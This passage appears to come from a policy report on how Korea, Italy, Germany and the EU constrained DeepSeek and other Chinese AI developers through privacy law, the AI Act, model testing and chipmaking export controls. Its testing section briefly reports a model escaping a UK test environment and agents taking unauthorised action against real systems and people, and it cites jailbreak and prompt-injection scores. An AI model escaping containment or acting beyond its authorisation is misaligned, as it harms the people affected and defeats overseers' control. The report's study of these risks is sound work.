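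DeepSeek made most of the substantive changes while the commission was still inspecting the service. On 17 March it added a setting that lets users keep their prompts out of AI training. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) notes that DeepSeek did this only after the commission had pointed out that the option was missing. On 28 March it submitted a revised privacy policy that met Korean requirements, and also added an age check to keep out children under 14.

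South Korea's privacy commission found that DeepSeek was passing users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or asking their consent. One of the four, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers for security and to improve the interface, but the commission answered that neither purpose required whole prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April.

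The commission published its findings on 24 April. It recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred and publish its privacy policy in Korean. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), a corrective recommendation isn't binding at first, but if the company accepts it within ten days, the law treats it as an enforceable order, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days.

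Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped. Christakis and Raj say that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them partially. If so, there is some doubt about how much of the package DeepSeek is legally bound to carry out.

The commission's head of investigations, Nam Seok, promised at least two follow-up reviews, while Christakis and Raj describe inspections at least twice a year. These reviews matter because some of the April findings relied at least partly on DeepSeek's own account. For example, DeepSeek still had to show that the training opt-out worked, and the commission had only the company's word that it had deleted the prompts held by Volcano Engine.

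The commission's inquiry also cast doubt on the intelligence service's accusation that DeepSeek collected users' typing patterns. DeepSeek's privacy policy did say that it collected them, but the company told the commission that it had written the clause before it finished designing the service and had never gathered such data anywhere. It deleted the reference. A ministry that has blocked the app on its own network has no particular reason to check whether the company's claim is true.

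The suspension was a temporary level 1 effect, but it led to several changes at level 2, which is more than Italy's data-protection order achieved. One change may have reached level 3, the product worldwide. During the inspection DeepSeek fixed several security weaknesses, including poor access controls around its development systems, and these fixes presumably protect users everywhere. But foreign media had already reported weaknesses of this kind, so DeepSeek might well have fixed them without Korean pressure.

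### Why DeepSeek gave Korea more than Italy

Christakis and Raj suggest three likely factors behind the difference: the Korean commission's threats were more credible, Korean law demanded a more accountable local representative, and Korea may have been worth more to DeepSeek than any single European country.

A reputation for toughness doesn't distinguish Korea from Italy very well, although the argument about credible threats rests mainly on the Korean commission's record. In an earlier case involving the payments company Kakao Pay, the commission had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Italy's Garante had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, a few weeks before it wrote to DeepSeek. DeepSeek told the AGCM that it had no offices outside China, so neither regulator could easily collect a fine. But the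 Korean commission did offer DeepSeek a clear way to return, with a list of fixes and the prospect of reopening, whereas the Garante imposed its order two days after its first letter.

The timing counts against the explanation based on a local representative. Korea strengthened its rule in April 2025, after DeepSeek had appointed a representative, added the opt-out and revised its policy. The stronger rule applies to foreign companies with a business unit in Korea, and DeepSeek apparently had none.

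On 21 May 2025 the Greek data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and within a week the company had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna. So DeepSeek would comply with a European order when the demand was specific and easy to meet. But having a representative did not make it noticeably more cooperative in Germany, where the Berlin authority was still waiting for a satisfactory answer a month later.

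Market value is the hardest explanation to judge, because Christakis and Raj give no revenue or user figures for Korea or Italy. The sums at stake in any one country were small for DeepSeek, which its founder was still funding himself. Korea could have mattered for other reasons, such as its many programmers and early adopters. But if DeepSeek saw little value in Italy, its conduct in the AGCM case is odd. It denied in January that it had entered the Italian market, yet in September it was offering to translate its terms for Italians.

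Christakis and Raj also point out that DeepSeek was very small. It was founded in 2023, reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released its R1 model in January 2025, and lacked the legal and compliance departments of a large technology company. Within a week of the Garante's first letter, regulators in Ireland, Korea and Croatia had also asked it for information, and others were examining the service or warning the public about it. DeepSeek's one-day reply to Rome therefore looks more like the haste of an overstretched company than a strategy of defiance. Its gradual improvement afterwards also suggests this. It introduced European privacy terms in February, appointed a representative in May and negotiated a settlement with the AGCM by the end of the year. Lack of staff explains why DeepSeek couldn't give every regulator early attention, but not why it gave that attention to Korea.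 DeepSeek has since raised about $15 billion, so a regulator opening a case now faces a company that can afford lawyers.

What the regulators demanded may explain the outcomes as much as any of this. Korea asked for translations, a setting, an age check, a local contact and an end to one unnecessary transfer. The AGCM asked for better warnings. DeepSeek could do all of that without moving its servers. The Garante objected to the storage of data in China, and Berlin wanted the flow of data to China to stop or to meet conditions that would be very hard for a Chinese company to satisfy. DeepSeek runs its service from China, so meeting those objections would mean changing how the whole business operates. On this reading, regulators in any country get the changes that are easy for a company to make but not the hard ones. The cases are too few to confirm it, but it explains the AGCM and Greek results,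 which the contrast between Europe and Korea does not.

### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop transferring data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June the commissioner, in coordination with three other German states, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content to an online platform, which must then examine the notice and decide what to do.

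The notices were not binding, and Apple and Google did not remove the app. Christakis and Raj found it still available in Germany in January 2026, so the result is below level 1.

The approach was attractive because two companies control most app distribution, and regulators can reach both through their large European businesses. But it left them to settle a complicated legal dispute about privacy, and different national authorities could send them conflicting notices. Christakis also argues that Berlin's legal reasoning was weak. In his view, the GDPR's special rules on transfers to other countries don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, as DeepSeek does, though other parts of the regulation still would.

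No regulator in Italy, Korea or Germany made Apple or Google remove the DeepSeek app. DeepSeek removed it in Italy and Korea, and it stayed in the stores in Germany. A government that wants an app removed against the developer's wishes needs the power to make the stores remove it.

### Downloads and use

The most quoted figure on DeepSeek's growth is weak evidence of what these measures achieved. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that downloads of DeepSeek models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1 came out. Christakis and Raj take this as a sign that regulation had no discernible effect on the company's global growth. But the figure counts downloads of model files, mostly by programmers and companies. None of the restrictions in Italy or Korea applied to those downloads, so the figure would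 have been much the same even if the app had vanished from both countries.

Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share, published in January 2026, are more relevant to regulators. Microsoft estimated the share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba, 43 percent in Russia, 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe, and found that it was low in North America and Europe. Microsoft has an interest in these findings because it sells competing AI services, and its president used them to urge Western companies and governments to pay more attention to Africa.

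Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators, device bans and security warnings together limited DeepSeek's use in the West. That is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations at least as well. People in Europe and North America have many American chatbots to choose from, while sanctions or other restrictions limit access to those services in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Price matters in much of Africa, and some Chinese phones come with DeepSeek already installed. The app stayed in German app stores, yet use is low across Europe as a whole. If the restrictions were the main cause, use should be noticeably higher in Germany than in Italy.

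A much better test would compare app downloads and website visits in the two countries before and after January 2025. Christakis and Raj quote no national figures for Italy, Korea, Taiwan or Australia. Korea's suspension stopped new downloads from the official stores for 72 days, more or less by definition, but that doesn't show how many people went to the website or to another chatbot.

Where restrictions reduce the use of DeepSeek, other suppliers benefit. Christakis and Raj think that in Europe these are mostly American companies. A government that restricts Chinese apps to become less dependent on foreign technology could end up more dependent on a different supplier.

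### What a restriction on the app misses

The simplest way around an app restriction is to use the website, as the Italian case showed. Users can also connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server in another country, so that a person in Milan appears to be in Madrid. A VPN would defeat a national block, and it also weakens some of the protections DeepSeek has agreed to. DeepSeek shows its Italian terms of use by default only when it detects an Italian internet address, although the warning below the chat box depends on the language of the prompt.

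Unlike the app, downloaded weights and other companies' hosting services may serve the government's purpose. When a firm in Turin runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines, its prompts don't go to Hangzhou, which removes the Garante's main worry. Largely for this reason, India's technology minister said in January 2025 that Indian servers could host DeepSeek after security checks. India's finance ministry had just told its staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices.

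But hosting the model locally doesn't address concerns about the model itself. Taiwan's worry about censorship applies to a downloaded copy too, since the copy keeps whatever slant it acquired in training. The American evaluators found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models used for comparison. Luxembourg's data-protection authority advised people against even installing the model files. Restricting the app deals only with the server, so a government needs to decide whether it objects to the server or the model before it chooses a measure.

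### Whether anything reached training

The Korean opt-out, which belongs at level 2, does affect training slightly. DeepSeek had been using people's prompts to develop its models, and since 17 March 2025 Korean users have been able to refuse. DeepSeek also trains on public web data, so losing some prompts from one country is unlikely to make a visible difference to a model. Christakis and Raj found no clear equivalent for Europeans in DeepSeek's December 2025 privacy policy, which suggests that DeepSeek treated the opt-out as a concession to one regulator.

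The Korean commission had ordered the destruction of models in the Kakao Pay case and could have asked the same of DeepSeek, but its recommendations went no further than deleting data. DeepSeek could therefore keep using any model it had already trained on Korean prompts.

DeepSeek made two further promises that would affect training if it kept them. One was in Korea, where it agreed to follow official guidelines on personal information in AI development. These include safeguards to keep sensitive details, such as resident registration numbers and bank accounts, out of training data taken from the web. The commission included the guidelines in its advisory recommendations, which are weaker than its corrective ones. DeepSeek offers the same models worldwide, so cleaner training data would affect users everywhere.

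The fourth Italian commitment is broader. DeepSeek told the AGCM that it would filter low-quality material from its training data, then use specialised question-and-answer pairs and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better answers, to reduce false output. It would also give its models access to current information from authoritative sources when they answer. According to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), the regulator called this effort "commendable". On paper, a middle power's consumer regulator obtained a binding commitment about how a Chinese frontier developer trains its models, which would be level 4.

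There are good reasons not to count the training pledge as such yet. The decision describes no target for the rate of false answers and no test for measuring it. DeepSeek had told the AGCM that it was already improving its training data, and every developer wants its models to make fewer mistakes, so much of this work would probably have happened anyway. The AGCM also considered the warnings sufficient to resolve its complaint without the pledge. In its April 2026 statement, it confirmed the warnings but said of the models only that DeepSeek had agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations.

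The 90 days for carrying out the commitments ended in mid-March 2026, and DeepSeek released its V4 model in April. Most decisions about that model's training data must have been made earlier. Even if V4 gives fewer false answers than its predecessor, that alone would not show that the Italian case contributed. A regulator negotiating the next settlement could ask for an agreed test in its own language, run on the models from before and after the change.

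## Applying AI law and safety tests to Chinese models

Privacy regulators could act on what DeepSeek did with people's data, but they had little power over the model itself. An AI law can impose duties that apply to the model. The developer may have to document how it built and tested the model, assess the risks before release, report serious incidents afterwards, and appoint a local representative who answers to the regulator for these duties.

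### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based and even if the model is free. Z.ai has not argued, as DeepSeek did in Italy, that it never entered the market. Jingsheng Hengxing Technology's *The Public Summary of Training Content for the GLM-5 Family* (2026) is a form that the Act requires for Z.ai's models. The company gave the month of each model's public release as the date it entered the EU market. The form lists the provider as a "Pte. Ltd." company, the usual designation for a private company in Singapore.

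The developer's obligations then depend on the model's licence and on whether the model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
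| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | yes | no | yes |
| Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

A model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, so publishing the weights isn't enough. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate commercial agreement, so K3 may not qualify.

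The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, times the number of training tokens. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token, so a strong model can stay below the threshold. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the model would exceed the threshold if it used more than about 56 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 2 percent, per token.

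EU officials saw that efficient training could weaken a test based on computing power. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that they were considering changing the threshold after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it.

The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The rules therefore already apply to DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, while R1, released in January 2025, has the later deadline.

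### What the Commission can do

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself if the documents are insufficient, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most Chinese developers this is a modest sum. If DeepSeek had a turnover of $1 billion, the higher of the two revenue estimates, 3 percent would be $30 million, or 0.2 percent of its latest funding round. The law uses the previous year's turnover, which is much lower for companies growing this fast, so the maximum fine may often be €15 million. Alibaba is an exception because its turnover includes a huge retail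 business. Losing the European market would hurt the others more than the fine, though the revenue figures in the second section suggest that most could afford that too.

### Code, representatives and information requests

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a ready-made way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Schwab and colleagues note that the code's detailed safety measures bind only signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, listed Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories in early 2026, and Z.ai ticked "No" on its form in August. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance in their own way.

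On the same form, Z.ai answered "N/A" to the question about an EU representative. That answer is correct only if its models are open-source and carry no systemic risk. The form doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it is correct, since it lists the amount of training text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens". Prighter already represents DeepSeek under EU privacy law. Prighter's founder, Mätzler, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the firm also represents model providers under the AI Act. That doesn't make it DeepSeek's representative under the Act, which requires a separate written mandate.

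Chinese companies received some of the AI Office's first information requests, which are not findings that a company broke the law. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that Chinese firms were among the recipients but named none. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies.

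### What the companies published

The training summaries are the best evidence so far that the Act has changed what Chinese developers do. As of 7 August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 39 summaries, of which only MiniMax's came from a Chinese company. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including those for DeepSeek-V4, Tencent's Hy3 and several ByteDance models.

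According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Most Chinese developers seemed to have no detailed summary in August, so the requests may well have prompted some of the new ones. But Z.ai's is dated 21 August, before the requests went out, so the start of enforcement may have been enough. The researchers also complain that summaries are very hard to find. Their December list omits Z.ai's, so Alibaba and Moonshot may have published summaries even though they aren't on the list either.

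The summaries vary in quality. The lab gave DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, near the bottom of its table, while MiniMax and Tencent scored slightly better for usefulness than OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can complete the form while disclosing very little. When asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, Z.ai listed ".com, .org, .net" and regional endings, along with some broad types of site. The lab found in August that no provider, Chinese or otherwise, had named the specific websites it used.

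The form asks which AI models the developer used to generate synthetic training data, and Z.ai replied that it had predominantly used its own. A month later, Anthropic named Z.ai among the companies it suspected of training on Claude's answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and "predominantly" allows for some use of other developers' models. Z.ai's reply could still matter later, because it is a public statement that the AI Office can check, and a company that gives false information in answer to a formal request risks a fine.

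For now this is a level 2 effect, since the developers added a document for the European market and may not have changed the model. The safety requests are more likely to affect training, because a developer that takes adversarial testing seriously may have to change a model that fails. But the companies' answers are confidential, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any of them changed a model.

### Korea and the other middle powers

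Korea's AI Basic Act is the only other law in the twenty-jurisdiction survey that puts binding risk-assessment duties on model developers across the economy. It covers models based on a capability threshold, their context of use, and government designation. The Act also requires certain foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea, under a rule separate from the one in privacy law.

The Korean duties apply to "AI business operators", which include companies that deploy models as well as those that build them. The government can therefore enforce these duties against a Korean firm that runs its service on downloaded Qwen weights, even if it can't enforce them against Alibaba. Schwab and colleagues found that the Korean Act deals with harm to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. Unlike the EU's code, it doesn't name biological weapons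 or loss of control among the risks to assess. Korea's duties to report serious incidents come from sector-specific rules, not the Act.

Elsewhere, governments require very little AI testing, though they have written a lot about it. The survey found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, spread over 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and two of those, Article 55 of the EU Act and Article 30 of Korea's, apply to the company that built the model. (The paper's abstract counts only the EU, which may reflect doubt about how much the Korean article requires.) Ninety of the 136 allow the company to assess itself.

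Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Japan has no binding AI law of this kind, but suppliers of generative AI to its government must have it tested before release and again after a major update. New South Wales requires its agencies to assess AI systems, including whether an official can shut one down without resistance. These rules apply only to public buyers, but a Chinese model that fails would lose those customers wherever its developer is based.

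### Testing without the developer's consent

Regulators often need a developer's cooperation to test a closed model. By May 2026, European officials had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a model's weights are open, an institute can download it, run it on its own machines, try a set of attacks and compare the results with those of other models. It can also publish its findings without asking the developer. Institutes can't test Qwen4-Max this way because Alibaba decided to withhold its weights.

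European researchers used this freedom soon after DeepSeek released R1. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, worked with ETH Zurich and the company LatticeFlow AI on COMPL-AI, a set of tests based on the AI Act's requirements. They tested two small models that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. One test measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and to prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model reads. ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?* reported that the Llama-based model scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.43 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 0.84 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The two DeepSeek models scored lowest of all the models the group had tested.

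These scores are weak evidence about DeepSeek's main models. The model that scored 0.15 is built on a Meta model and has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 2 70B. Comparing each model with its own base would better show the effect of DeepSeek's training. INSAIT did this for toxic content and found that both models produced less of it than their bases. Article 15 of the AI Act, under which ITPro suggests the low score could be a problem, covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, not general-purpose models as such. A company that built a high-risk system on the model would have to address the weakness.

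The most worrying result from a middle power's public institute is Kimi K3's escape from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the institute published an account of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues report 19 events in ten runs but don't break the figure down by developer, so it can't be used to measure K3's safeguards. Beijing's proposed export ban is a better explanation than the British tests for the weaker cyber abilities of Moonshot's later model.

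The survey covered safety and evaluation institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including the UK, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada. Only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on its findings; the others can't force a developer to respond. The European Commission is now building its own secure test environments. It could test an open-weight Chinese model there without the developer's help, and make a legal demand if the model did badly.

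Tests of downloaded weights miss any filters that the developer runs on its own servers, so they can make the official service look less safe than it is. They more accurately show what a determined attacker can get from the model, since anyone with the weights can run it without those filters.

### If the developer ignores the law

If a developer with no European office publishes a model's weights and doesn't answer the AI Office's letters, the Commission could fine it but would struggle to collect the money. Friedl (2025) notes that regulators can also fine a developer's representative, but if the developer never appointed one, they have nobody in the EU to pursue. The Commission could then order the model off the market. Even if the developer took down its download page, copies would remain on other companies' servers and with the thousands of people who had already downloaded the weights.

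American experience suggests that governments would struggle even to identify who still used the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Some of it is inside other products. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Composer 2 model in Cursor, a coding tool, is built on a version of Kimi, and that Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Qwen.

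The Commission would have more influence over large cloud companies. Amazon sells access to GLM-5.3 and has a big European business to protect, so if the Commission ordered the model off the market, Amazon would probably stop offering it in Europe. That would cost Z.ai its share of the revenue. It would not affect a bank that had installed the weights on its own computers.

So far several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have complied with the Act, at least formally, even though ignoring it would have had few immediate consequences. As in the privacy cases, the changes they made were easy to make. A demand to retrain a model or delay its release would test their willingness to comply much more, and the Commission has not yet announced one for a Chinese developer.

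Governments can also regulate the companies that use the models. The Trump administration has discussed making American firms disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. A middle power could adopt a similar rule for its own companies, which have local offices and can't easily ignore it. The government would learn where the models are used, but its own companies would bear the cost, and the developers would have no new reason to make the models safer.

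## Controlling exports of chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking equipment restrict the machines that make the chips, so they act much earlier than AI laws, which apply to finished models. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses Dutch lithography machines to make processors for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which developers buy or rent to train or run their models. Few middle-power measures could plausibly affect level 4, the training and release of frontier models, but these controls could because Chinese companies can't yet make the best chipmaking machines themselves.

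### How a chip is printed

A chip begins as part of a blank silicon disc called a wafer. One machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate called a mask to project a shrunken image of the pattern onto the wafer. A developing machine washes away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath or deposit new material on top. Measuring tools check that the new layer lines up with the one below. For an advanced chip, the factory repeats this cycle dozens of times.

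A handful of companies supply the equipment and materials for the hardest steps in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. It also makes most of the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Japan's Nikon is the only other established maker of these. Tokyo Electron leads in machines that coat wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and develop it. Japanese chemical companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make most of the advanced photoresists. The American company KLA is the largest maker of measurement equipment, but Japan's Lasertec makes the main tools for inspecting EUV masks.

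The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly *k* × λ / NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on the factory's process and can't go below 0.25. With *k* at 0.3, an immersion DUV machine (λ = 193 nanometres, NA = 1.35) prints lines about 43 nanometres wide, and a standard EUV machine (λ = 13.5 nanometres, NA = 0.33) prints lines about 12 nanometres wide. Names such as "5-nanometre chip" are labels for a generation of technology and no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

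Chipmakers can print features smaller than the DUV limit by using multiple patterning. They split one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and print them in turn, shifting each so that its lines fall between those already printed. They can also print one set of lines, grow a thin coating on both sides of each line and then remove the original lines, which leaves twice as many. Both methods add processing steps, and each step can damage or misalign features. If each pass left 99 percent of the chips intact, printing ten layers would leave about 90 percent of the chips usable with one pass per layer, but only 67 percent with four.

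The real penalty appears to be larger. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40 percent when Chinese factories make advanced chips this way, compared with the usual 80 percent. At that yield each usable chip costs twice as much, before adding the cost of the extra passes. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that Chinese companies could use DUV machines to make 7-nanometre, 5-nanometre and possibly 3-nanometre chips, but that the results would get steadily worse and it would make no economic sense. Poor economics may not stop a company like Huawei, which has few other places to get its chips made. But Chinese chipmakers may be close to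 a physical limit. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that they can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

### The controls from 2019 to 2025

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. During Donald Trump's first term a Chinese customer had one on order, and it contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale on its own. The secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, raised the order with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the licence lapse. This account comes from Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter that uses the story to argue for leaving such bargaining to Trump.

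Later rules moved down to older machines and out to other steps in the process.

| In force from | Government | What needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines, with no licence granted for China |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion DUV machines, and some deposition equipment |
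| Late 2023 | United States | ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i, for some Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules name China. Japan offers simpler procedures for exports to 42 destinations, but China is not one of them. The Dutch rules identify lithography machines by performance, including how precisely they can align one exposure with another. The 2023 rule covered machines that align exposures to within 1.5 nanometres, and the 2024 rule extended this to 2.4 nanometres. Alignment is a sensible test because it largely determines how well a machine can do multiple patterning.

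The United States restricted ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines on the grounds that they contain some American parts. For about a year ASML struggled to get licences from two governments, and Dutch MPs asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. The Netherlands regained control of the licensing in September 2024 by adopting the rule the United States wanted, and tportal reported that it copied the relevant American wording. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision for the country's own security.

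None of these rules makes a licence depend on how Chinese companies test or release AI models. The controls can limit how many chips a developer gets, but they give it no reason to train more carefully.

### Machines, buyers and factories

A government can require a licence to export a machine to anyone in China, or only to certain buyers. Buyer lists do less damage to ordinary trade but are easier to evade. In the Senate Democrats' statement *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors of the bill, which is now before the US Congress, describe the existing American controls as a patchwork that Beijing bypasses through front companies.

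A chipmaker can also get around a list of factories by ordering a machine for a plant that makes older chips and later moving it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that the bill would therefore consider whole companies and their affiliates, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) combines the two approaches. It would ban exports to anywhere in China of listed machines, including every immersion DUV machine and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory. It would also bar named companies, their affiliates and their joint-venture partners from receiving nearly all equipment and parts with any American content or technology. Existing foreign-owned factories in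 China would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

The bill's countrywide restrictions would affect much more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. It is hard to draw that line by machine type, because some older machines can help make advanced chips through multiple patterning. The Dutch government prefers to judge each sale separately, which can allow sales to a car-chip factory but depends on officials knowing where a machine will end up.

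### Servicing

A ban on new sales would not stop the machines already in China. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If that is right, a sales ban at the end of 2026 might only begin to limit their output in late 2029.

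Restrictions on servicing affect every installed machine. Lithography machines need cleaning, software updates, frequent recalibration and new parts for their light sources, and chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers for much of this. A government can't take back a machine that ASML has delivered, but it can refuse a licence for the next repair and reverse that decision later. The Senate bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, training and advice on maintenance.

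How fast a servicing ban would work is much less certain. IO+ states that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months, but it gives no source and doesn't say how far they would fall. A decline is plausible, especially for multiple patterning, where small alignment errors ruin chips. If yield fell from 40 to 30 percent, a factory would lose a quarter of its usable advanced chips. But the timing would depend on how many spare parts the factory had stored, how skilled its own engineers were, and whether it could strip some machines to repair others. The bill's months of warning would also give Chinese companies time to buy parts. Governments shouldn't plan around the estimate of 12 to 18 months until someone publishes evidence for it.

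Chinese companies could also learn from the machines ASML left behind. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by the Hindustan Times, expects the machines to go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. A narrower ban might limit this. The Amuse on X essay describes a possible deal in which the Dutch would end service for the most capable machines at several advanced factories, in return for case-by-case licences for a defined set of older ones.

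### The MATCH Act

Until now, Washington has mostly had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, or find American parts in a machine to control it directly. The MATCH Act would set a deadline for those governments to adopt controls equivalent to America's. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would control their companies' exports directly. Its authority would rest on the foreign direct product rule, which already covers some foreign chipmaking equipment, and on the presence of any American content in a machine.

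The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) originally set the same 150-day deadline as the Senate bill, but a replacement text in committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), relaxed it.

| | Senate bill | House replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Machines covered | All immersion DUV, several other named types, and more by review | Those that officials identify in a yearly review |
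| Factories covered | Advanced-chip factories, named companies and their affiliates, and Chinese toolmakers | Advanced-chip factories that officials identify |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027 under the Senate version and until 28 August under the House version, or 27 October with the House version's extension.

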